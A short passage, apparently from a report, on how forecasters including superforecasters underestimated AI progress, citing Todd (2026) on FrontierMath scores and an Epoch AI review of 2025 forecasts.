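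Forecasters outside government have also underestimated AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, people with the best records in predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress the most. However, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for 2025 were close on most of the tests it examined. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 per cent by September. Because the forecasts were numerical, Todd could trace the underestimates to two mistakes, correct those mistakes by the end of 2025 and make more accurate forecasts afterwards.
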